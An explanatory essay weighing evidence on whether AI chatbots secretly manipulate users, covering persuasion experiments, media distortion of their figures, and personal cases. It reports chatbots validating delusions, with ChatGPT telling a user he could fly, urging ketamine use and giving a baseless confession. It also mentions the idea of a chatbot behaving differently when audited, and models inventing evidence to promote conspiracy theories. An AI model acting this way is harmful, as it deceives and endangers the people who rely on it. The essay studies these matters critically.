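A good test would change the estimate much more. Suppose outsiders run one that detects steering 80% of the time when it exists and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't. If this test finds nothing, the estimate should drop from 20% to 5%.

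Several results would count as evidence against the popular claim:

- Auditors use ordinary accounts to ask a chatbot thousands of matched questions that differ only in the party or brand they mention, and find no consistent tilt.
- Researchers randomly give some people access to a chatbot for months, and their opinions and purchases do not drift away from those of a control group in the direction that the supposed manipulator would want. The margin of error would have to be narrow enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter.
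- Inspectors with access to system prompts and training records find no instruction or reward that favours a hidden sponsor or cause.

An audit can miss manipulation if a chatbot behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced its cars' pollution only while the tests were running. Researchers helped to expose the scheme by measuring exhaust on the road, and a chatbot audit would similarly need to look like everyday use. Even then, it could miss an operator that steered a few selected people on one subject. But the popular claim is about large numbers of people, and a large effect is harder to hide from a well-designed study. Researchers can test the claim if a believer names a product, the direction of its influence and a rough size of effect, but no study can count against it if the believer changes these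 details after every negative result.

### Popcorn and personality profiles

In September 1957, a few months after Vance Packard's book on advertisers' hidden methods came out, the market researcher James Vicary held a press conference in New York. He said he had secretly flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen of a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, for 1/3,000 of a second at a time. He claimed that more than 45,000 people had seen the films over six weeks, and that popcorn sales had risen by over half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. The story caused outrage, and the US broadcasters' association told its members not to use the technique.

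Vicary never published his data. When he demonstrated the technique to politicians and regulators in Washington in January 1958, it had no obvious effect on them. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran its own test the same year, flashing "Phone now" 352 times during a television programme after telling viewers that it would contain a hidden message. Telephone use did not go up. Nearly 500 viewers wrote in to guess the message. None got it right, but almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty. They had apparently heard about Vicary's popcorn claim and mistook ordinary hunger or thirst for an effect of the message.

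In 1962, Vicary told the trade magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to be meaningful, and called the project a gimmick. Hidden messages can have some effect. In 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues found that flashing the name of a drink made people in a laboratory more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. Their result doesn't support Vicary's claim that hidden messages increased a cinema's popcorn sales by half.

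Cambridge Analytica is a more complicated case because much of the wrongdoing was real. In 2014, the academic Aleksandr Kogan offered Facebook users a personality quiz app that also collected data about their friends. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook later estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica's parent group. In 2016, Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, told an audience that the company had four or five thousand data points on every adult in the United States and could use them to predict people's personalities and tailor political advertisements to them. In 2018, Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told journalists that the company had targeted people's "inner demons". Many readers concluded that it had put Donald Trump in the White House and taken Britain out of the EU.

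Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had probably exaggerated how much data it held, and that it mostly used widely available techniques. In internal messages, some staff doubted the accuracy of their own models. The regulator also found no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond some early work with the UK Independence Party. US regulators had already concluded in 2019 that the company had deceived Facebook users about what it was collecting.

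In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon says he thinks AI has revived a myth about targeting. He writes that critics called the company's targeting claims marketing hype from the start, and that later research has largely debunked them. "Largely" is fair, because some research did find an effect. In 2017, Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published Facebook experiments in which advertisements matched to people's personalities produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But the campaign behind that figure reached more than three million people and led to only 390 purchases. Critics also pointed out that Facebook's own software had helped decide who saw each advertisement, so the groups were not properly random.

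Claims of secret power over the public were good advertising for Vicary and Cambridge Analytica, but the public heard them as a warning. A company's boasts about how persuasive its AI is can also attract customers, even if they alarm the public.

### Old alarms and reasonable distrust

People have had similar fears about many new media. The Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context* gives the example of "reading addiction", which some people in the 18th century feared would lead the young to copy risky behaviour from novels. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Altay and Acerbi mention the unfounded story that Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* caused mass hysteria among millions of Americans. They think the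 story spread because people are ready to blame new technology and to see others as gullible.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) explains why panics about new technologies keep recurring. A new technology spreads and the public becomes worried, often about children. Politicians want to respond, so they ask scientists for evidence. The scientists have no general theory from earlier technologies to build on, so they start from scratch. By the time they have useful answers, the public is worried about a newer technology.

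Orben's account helps explain why people would fear chatbots even if chatbots were harmless, but it can't show that they are harmless. Her main complaint is that research is slow and repetitive, which would be a problem even if the public's worries were justified. A list of past panics also leaves out the warnings that turned out to be right, so it can't show how often such warnings are wrong. And chatbots differ in important ways from earlier technologies such as the novel, because they adapt their answers to each user and their operators can change how they behave overnight.

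Distrust is also a reasonable response to companies that keep secrets. Stokes (2026), in *There's more to conspiracy theories than meets the eye*, points out that conspiracies do happen, so the challenge is to know how to react to theories about them rather than reject them all. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether showing them fewer positive or negative posts would affect their mood. It did not tell them, and most people learned of the experiment only when a scientific journal published the results more than two years later. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly less positive ones themselves, a difference of about one word in a thousand.

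## How news reports and influencers spread the fear

Most people learn about experiments on AI persuasion from news sites, videos and friends rather than from the papers, and the findings can change along the way. In May 2026 Richard Lachman, a Canadian professor of digital media, wrote *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. Lachman (2026) warns of sales pitches that are invisible, play on each person's fears and sound like a trusted friend. He writes that studies show personalised AI content is "65 per cent more persuasive" than messages from humans or from AI without personal data, and "four times as effective at changing political opinions as advertising".

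Lachman does not name the studies. The first number probably comes from an experiment that compared personalised AI with humans and ordinary AI. The best-known result of that experiment was 64.4%.

### What the 64% measured

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment, in which 900 Americans took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

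People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human who didn't have it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Salvi and colleagues also reported that when GPT-4 with personal data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time and the human 35.6% of the time. This is the same result in another form, because 64.4 divided by 35.6 is 1.81, which is 81% above even odds of 1.

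Neither of them means "65% more persuasive". The 64% figure is the share of untied comparisons in which GPT-4 came out ahead, and it doesn't measure by how much. A football team could likewise win 64 of every 100 matches that don't end in a draw, most of them by a single goal. If half of all comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would come out ahead in only about 32% of them.

Calculating what percentage more persuasive GPT-4 was than humans requires knowing how far the humans moved people. But participants who debated a human tended to move away from their opponent's view and towards the side they had been told to argue, so a 65% increase on that effect has no sensible meaning. The difference in points is easier to interpret. In a simpler analysis, which the researchers considered less suitable for this kind of data, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale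 than human opponents did.

The 81% is also uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 26% to 161%, which corresponds to GPT-4 winning between 56% and 72% of the untied comparisons. Without personal data, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human. Its odds were about 49% higher with the data than without, so the number 65 is wrong for that comparison too. On subjects where people held strong opinions, even the personalised version's advantage could have been due to chance. Other experiments, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no evidence that tailored messages persuaded people more than a single generic one.

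Salvi and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, not a realistic test of how persuasive these models are in everyday life. The human debaters had only a few minutes for each stage, and some had to defend positions they didn't hold. The experiment is also weak support for the fear that people won't notice when an AI is trying to persuade them, because participants who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI about three times out of four.

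### One article in many places

Other summaries had dropped some of these details before Lachman wrote his article. *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, on the science news site Scimex, reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64% of the time", without mentioning the ties. A video on systems-analysis.ru's *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* calls the result "A Landslide Victory (+81.2%)". *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* (Dolan, 2025), on the psychology news site PsyPost, opens with the much milder claim that ChatGPT "can be more persuasive" than human opponents when it has basic personal information.

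The Conversation lets other outlets republish its articles for free, so one author's mistake can quickly appear in many places. Stuff published Lachman's article as *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you* (2026) on 13 May, his university posted it on 19 May, and the Canadian magazine The Tyee ran it on 27 May. A reader who saw "65 per cent" on all three sites might think that each site had confirmed it separately. The Tyee also changed the headline from a question to a statement, *Your AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Your Behaviour* (Lachman, 2026).

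The South African news site Daily Maverick used the number to introduce a reader poll, *Is your AI chatbot subtly reshaping your mind?* The poll opens with the claim that "a new study has revealed that AI is 65% more persuasive than humans". This omits the condition that the AI's messages were personalised, and it cites a new study when the source was an article that mentioned unnamed studies. The site then asks readers whether they trust their chatbot to remain neutral. Because readers see the claim first, their answers would be a poor guide to what they had thought beforehand.

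In Greece, the newspaper To Vima combined Lachman's two numbers into the statement that personalised AI messages are "far more persuasive than conventional advertising". In China, Liu (2026) retold Lachman's article for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily on 5 June and gave both numbers. The headline, *AI与人丨聊天机器人正悄然左右人类选择*, means "Chatbots are quietly steering human choices", but Liu writes in the text only that they "may" be doing so. Several of Lachman's other statements are also stronger in Liu's version.

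| Topic | Lachman | Liu (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads users' emotions | Vendors "suggest" that it works | Vendors "admit" that it works |
| Algorithms that trap people in filter bubbles | Scholars "have long argued" this | Research "has long confirmed" this |
| Persuasion that serves someone else's interests | Happens "sometimes" | Happens "more often" than welcome persuasion |

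The change from "suggest" to "admit" matters most. A company that says its software can detect loneliness and adjust its sales pitch is advertising, but the word "admit" makes the claim more believable because the company seems to be revealing something it would rather hide.

Xinhua reposted the story the same morning under the title *聊天机器人正悄然左右人类选择* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its copy probably gave the numbers more authority, but it added no evidence for them.

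Both Chinese versions describe the author as a professor of cultural sociology and comparative history at the State University of New York at Albany, but Lachman works at Toronto Metropolitan University. The description seems to refer to Richard Lachmann, with two n's. The University at Albany's *Richard Lachmann* lists comparative and historical sociology among his areas of expertise. He died in September 2021, according to *Commemorating Richard Lachmann* by his former colleague Major (2023), so he could not have written an article about chatbots in 2026. The mistake does not make the article's claims false, but it suggests that nobody checked them carefully.

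### Four times as persuasive as what?

The advertising claim has a firmer basis. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article (Waldron, 2026), describes an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers had tested during the two previous elections. A chatbot that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. If the advertisements moved people by about one point, as the first comparison implies, the second chatbot was only about one and a half times as effective as the advertisements.

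"Four times" is therefore accurate for one chatbot and one group of voters. The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper, applied it to "a brief conversation with a trained chatbot" in general. Lachman applied it to personalised content, in an article about pitches that people can't see. But the experiment's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the experiment compared conversations with advertisements, not tailored messages with generic ones. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives the results for both chatbots.

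In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. If advertisements in those countries are as weak as the American ones, the "four times" figure could be too low.

Someone who read only the headline of Scientific American's story on the same research, *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, would probably imagine a bigger effect than the one the story reports for Americans. In it, David Rand, a senior author of the research, says the chatbots moved Americans by a couple of percentage points, "which is not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from traditional advertisements. The headline does have some justification, because Rand told Waldron that the results in Canada and Poland were "shockingly large".

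Wilkins reports in the Futurism article *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds* that the US chatbots persuaded roughly one person in 25 to change their vote. That would be enough to change the result of a close election if most voters had such a conversation. But 24 out of 25 people did not switch, which is just as important to a reader who wonders whether a chatbot has changed their own mind. Neither headline mentions that the chatbots were arguing openly, so a worried reader could take both as evidence of secret influence.

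### Videos and personal stories

On 2 November 2025, Anthony Duncan posted a TikTok video about what he calls his AI psychosis. It got more than 1.3 million views within days, according to the Daily Dot's *I accused all my family of being Satanic* (2025). Duncan said he had started using ChatGPT in May 2023 and eventually talked to it nonstop, even about everyday decisions. He came to believe that he was a federal agent and a shape-shifting being, and that his allergy medicine enhanced his psychic abilities. He cut himself off from friends and family, lost his job and went into psychiatric care in June 2025.

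His story is alarming and may well be accurate, but it can't show how often this happens or whether he would have become ill without ChatGPT. He said the chatbot made him feel his delusions were true, which is a claim about harmful agreement rather than deliberate manipulation by a company. One commenter wrote that ChatGPT could worsen or trigger psychosis without being its sole cause. The view count is hard to interpret because it includes people who watched twice, scrolled past after a few seconds or didn't believe him.

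In the summer of 2025, the venture capitalist Geoff Lewis posted a video that was widely shared as a warning about ChatGPT. Lewis himself blamed an invisible "non-governmental system", which he said had targeted him first, turned colleagues against people and "erased" 12 of them. The Daily Dot's *I've never seen a mental illness accelerate so rapidly* notes that his investment firm has backed OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Lewis also posted screenshots of ChatGPT's answers. Viewers noticed that terms such as "containment measures" resembled the language of the SCP Foundation, a website where people jointly write horror stories in the style of official reports. The chatbot had probably imitated the genre in response to his messages.

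Lewis denied that he was unwell and insisted that the system was real. The theory that ChatGPT was behind his beliefs came from viewers of the video. Some of them called it AI-induced psychosis, though they knew him only from his posts. Their explanation is plausible, but Lewis does not say in the video that a chatbot manipulated him.

### When a chatbot confesses

Eugene Torres said ChatGPT had manipulated him, and ChatGPT agreed. The New York Times reported his case in June 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities* retells it. Torres had asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. Over a long series of conversations, the chatbot told him he was a chosen one who would break the system, encouraged him to take high doses of ketamine and cut ties with friends and family, and said he would fly if he jumped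 from a 19-storey building.

When Torres became suspicious and confronted the chatbot, it said it had manipulated him and 12 other people. It also urged him to expose OpenAI so that the company could undergo a "moral reformation". Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), an article for psychiatrists about harm from chatbots, says that the bot "sheepishly confessed", as though the confession were true. But the article also warns that chatbots validate whatever users believe and lie when caught saying false things, which are both reasons to doubt the confession.

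A person's confession can be good evidence because people usually know what they have done and rarely make up a crime when admitting to it would harm them. ChatGPT, however, generated its confession by continuing the conversation, a long story about a hidden system that ended with an accusation. In stories like that, the villain often confesses. Post-training that rewards agreement would make this continuation even more likely. ChatGPT also could not search other customers' conversations to count its victims, and it had no access to OpenAI's private decisions. It could generate the number 12 without evidence, just as it had generated the claim that Torres could fly.

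Lewis also spoke of 12 victims, which someone who already believed in a plot might take as confirmation. The number could be a coincidence. If Lewis got it from ChatGPT, it could also have come from similar stories that the model had learned to imitate.

Such a confession is weak evidence, as a simple test could show. Someone could open 100 new conversations with the same chatbot, accusing it of manipulation in half of them and of being too neutral to be useful in the other half. If it apologised for whatever the user accused it of, the apologies would show only that it tends to agree. A confession is evidence of a plan only if the chatbot would be more likely to confess when there is a plan than when there isn't, and a denial is weak evidence for the same reason.

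What a chatbot says about itself can sometimes be useful evidence. If many users independently got it to repeat the same hidden instructions word for word, there would be good reason to think the instructions were real, and the operator's records could show whether they were. The chatbot's confession to Torres contained nothing that outsiders could check in this way.

His conversations are still evidence of a serious fault, because a product used by the public told a man he could fly. OpenAI said it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify" harmful behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, suspects that the company may have trained the model to encourage delusions because longer conversations bring in more money. Tom's Hardware quotes his remark that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation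 like "an additional monthly user". The extra money would give OpenAI a motive, but it doesn't show that the company encouraged delusions deliberately. Rewarding a model for keeping people talking could have the same result without anyone wanting users to lose touch with reality.

Retelling can also make cases seem more numerous than they are. Psychiatric Times reports that ChatGPT confirmed a user's belief that he was the "chosen one" and, separately, that a chatbot convinced a man he lived in a simulation. Both descriptions fit Torres, and the article cites the New York Times for both, so it may have counted one person twice. The article acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal, because nobody had monitored such harms systematically.

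That lack of monitoring makes the original reporting valuable. Conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders learn about many failures only when users or their families come forward. The New York Times brought several cases to public attention and got the company to respond. Such reporting can show that a fault exists even if it doesn't show that the fault is common.

### Who benefits from the fear

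Lachman mentions his book on persuasion and AI in his article, and a frightening statistic may help sell it. Partisan groups such as MRC Free Speech America can use fear of chatbots to win support. News sites attract readers with alarming headlines. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware story pointed out that the New York Times was suing OpenAI while it reported on ChatGPT's failures.

Like Cambridge Analytica's boasts, companies' claims that AI can read and exploit emotions can attract customers, and critics who repeat those claims as warnings give the companies free publicity. Researchers may get more attention and funding if they find large effects, though Rand played down his American result when he could have exaggerated it.

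None of this shows that a claim is false. Critics can sell books about real dangers, and a newspaper can sue a company and still report accurately on its products. AI companies also have an interest in telling the public that their chatbots are harmless. A motive is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, and in Lachman's case, one number is wrong and another applies to far fewer situations than he implies.

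### Whether coverage causes the fear

These examples show that some alarming reports reach large audiences, but not that the reports made anyone believe in secret manipulation. People who already distrusted chatbots may have been more likely to click on them.

*Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a study of the 2024 US presidential election in which four out of five respondents were worried about AI's role in election misinformation. Those who followed more news about AI were more worried. The news may have worried them, or worry may have led them to follow the news. People who care a lot about politics might also worry more and follow more news about AI.

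*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial experimental test of these explanations. The researchers surveyed 815 Americans before and after giving them several pages of articles about AI. A group of 97 read about its dangers, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, this group thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The data fitted a change in the first view about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in the second about 37 times better.

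The articles did not make readers hold developers more responsible for harm, and the evidence on whether they made readers more afraid of losing control to AI was inconclusive. So a strong warning can make people gloomier about AI without making them blame the companies more, and blaming the companies is closer to the popular claim.

The other 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or about the systems that recommend products and videos. Some read versions that described the technology in human terms, for instance saying that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read versions that referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to participants' views. In this experiment, what the articles said about AI mattered more than whether they described it as if it had a mind, which people often criticise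 journalists for doing. But the neutral articles made no accusations. "The chatbot manipulated him" might affect readers differently from "the chatbot's answers misled him", because only the first implies an aim.

The result for the warning is less certain than its huge ratio suggests. Hou and colleagues compared the warned group only with its own earlier answers, not with a control group, so some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly. The questions before and after also differed, which makes the answers harder to compare. The researchers paid people to read the articles and excluded those who did badly on a comprehension test, whereas most people online skim. They measured opinions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The articles were about catastrophe, not chatbots that secretly steer their users.

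A more direct experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly give each participant an accurate summary of the GPT-4 debates, the "65 per cent" version or an article about gardening. They could then ask participants directly about hidden influence, which pollsters have not yet done, and ask again a month later. Comparing answers from the accurate-summary and gardening groups would show the effect of reporting the research at all, and comparing the two summary groups would show the effect of getting the number wrong.

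## How far chatbots change minds when they argue openly

Chatbots can change people's minds, at least when people agree to talk to them. In most experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot that argued for one side moved opinions by 2 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. The size of the effect depended heavily on the topic. When researchers checked political opinions again a month later, more than half of the change had faded.

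### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (Science, December 2025), reports the largest of these experiments. The team, which included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues and were balanced between left and right. In the treatment group, the system prompt specified which position the model should argue for. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

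The researchers needed a control group because people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. On average, the treatment group ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than the control group. Among participants who initially disagreed with that position, the difference was 15.2 points. These participants had more room to move, since someone who already rates a statement at 95 can only go up by 5.

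Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. But much of the effect didn't depend on conversation. Participants who just read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added another 2.9.

### What made the models more persuasive

The researchers also compared models, training methods and instructions. For each change, the table shows the effect of a conversation without it, in points, and how much the change added.

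| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, freely downloadable models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power for training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
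| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness most likely comes from post-training. That difference is slightly larger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI keeps its training methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it made the newer version more persuasive on purpose or as a side effect of some other improvement.

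Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. They report that this increased the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This increase is consistent with the study's best-known figure, that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive. The method worked less well on commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

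The result for the small model matters because a campaign or a foreign government could use such a model without an AI company's help, so the safeguards companies build into their own chatbots would not apply.

In the prompting tests, the basic instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked 27% better, with an effect of 10.6 points instead of 8.3. Some techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Another was deep canvassing, in which the campaigner asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

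Personal information mattered least, although fears about Cambridge Analytica were mostly about its use. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point. Salvi and colleagues found a bigger benefit from personal data in their debates, but they had far fewer participants and a wide margin of error. A chatbot that has talked to someone every day for a year may have much more information about them than these models had, so the experiments don't rule out a larger effect in that case.

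To find out what the most persuasive models had in common, the researchers counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the study. The researchers did not control the number of claims, so something that varies with it, such as the length of replies, may explain part of the link. But instructions and training methods that increased the number of claims also tended to increase persuasion, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

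### More claims, more mistakes

Persuading people with facts would be harmless if the facts were true. The researchers had an AI model with web access check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. They had first confirmed on a sample that the model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The more persuasive versions were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the older version.

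Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and use of personal information. The average effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average for the whole study was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person would hear about seven inaccurate claims in a conversation instead of about one.

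The inaccurate claims may not be what persuades people. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest that mistakes are mostly a by-product of making many claims quickly, since a model that has to make 25 claims for one side of a narrow issue may run out of true ones.

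A voter who hears the false claims is misled either way, like the voters in the tram example who heard that fares would not rise.

### Voters in three countries

Many of the UK participants had probably never thought much about the issue they were given. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns, in a study published in Nature in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of their country's two leading candidates.

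The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved American opposition voters by only 3.9 points, and the one that argued for Donald Trump by 1.51, compared with about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so a chatbot had little new to tell them. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which fewer people probably had firm opinions.

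Facts were again important, and the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones.

One month after the first UK experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a voter persuaded in September may have partly changed back by November. Effects on other beliefs can last longer. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. Perhaps political opinions drift back because people keep hearing the other side's arguments, while someone who has given up a conspiracy theory may never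 hear a new argument for it.

### Why points are not votes

The same average shift of 4 points can change many votes or none, so it does not necessarily mean 4 votes out of 100. Imagine 100 people who prefer Trump. Each rates their preference from 0 (certain to vote for Trump) to 100 (certain to vote for Harris), and votes for Harris only if the rating is above 50.

| What the conversations do | Average shift | Votes changed |
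|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up 4 points, and nobody started above 45 | 4 | 0 |
| Everyone moves up 4 points, and ten people started at 48 while the rest were below 45 | 4 | 10 |
| Four people go from 0 to 100, and nobody else moves | 4 | 4 |

The number of votes that change depends on how many people start out nearly undecided. Few Americans were undecided between Trump and Harris, so an average shift of 4 points could have changed fewer than 4 votes in 100.

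The opposite can happen with a less familiar issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) mainly tested hidden persuasion, but at the end some participants also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The conversation moved their views by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equal to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

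The researchers then treated their question about a basic income of $1,500 a month as an imaginary referendum, counting supporters as yes votes and everybody else, including neutral participants, as no votes. The conversation increased the share of votes for the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points, nearly twice what the shift on the scale would suggest. Many participants were probably near the dividing line, because basic income gets little attention from American politicians and few people have settled views on it.

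The experiment recorded answers given within minutes of the conversation, not real votes, and participants heard no reply from opponents. Predicting an election from a chatbot experiment would also require knowing how many voters would have such a conversation and how much of the effect would last until polling day.

### Arguing for things that are false

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether chatbots are less persuasive when arguing for falsehoods than for truths, as they would be if people were good at spotting bad arguments. In the first, a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at arguing against them. The ordinary version also attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. It raised belief by 11.9 points, close to the 12.9 points by which it reduced belief when arguing against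 a theory.

In the third experiment, the researchers also told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against a theory, it was about as effective as before, reducing belief by 11.0 points.

Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it listed the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was about two-thirds as large as the ordinary version's.

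The accuracy instruction weakened the chatbot's arguments because about nine in ten of the theories were false, and there isn't much true evidence for a false theory. It is easier to argue accurately for a higher minimum wage, since there are facts on both sides. So an honest chatbot may be much worse at promoting flat-earth beliefs but still be very persuasive about politics.

Even for conspiracy theories, accuracy doesn't fully protect people, because a chatbot can mislead them by selecting true facts and leaving out context, which researchers call paltering. For example, it could truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, and let the user conclude that aircraft are spraying mind-control chemicals. A fact-checker who looked at each sentence separately might find no errors. In the experiment with the accuracy instruction, conversations promoting a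 conspiracy theory still raised belief by about 5 points in the quarter where the chatbot's claims were most accurate.

The fourth experiment used four newer models with their usual safeguards, but gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change in belief when told to argue against it | False claims when told to promote it |
|---|---|---|---|
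| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | Reduced belief | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it. This shows that a company can build a capable chatbot that is hard to use for propaganda, though the other three models did not resist the instruction. Claude shifted people's views at least as much as Gemini and Grok did, although its share of false claims was about half theirs. This is further evidence that false claims are not especially persuasive.

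Correction worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants in the promotion group that the chatbot had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted one by one in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below. But the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had heard. People misled by a chatbot at home usually get no such correction and may never learn that they were misled.

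People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. After a chatbot had argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Grok or Gemini had promoted the theory, that share rose by between 4 and 9 points, though each increase could have been due to chance. Participants may have worried about their reputations or been less convinced than their ratings suggested.

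People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, perhaps because they have seen chatbots make mistakes. *Just the Facts* (2026), which pools three experiments on arguing against conspiracy theories, also finds that belief fell more among people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues found no clear link between how much people's beliefs changed and their age, race, religiosity or political views.

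### What the average hides

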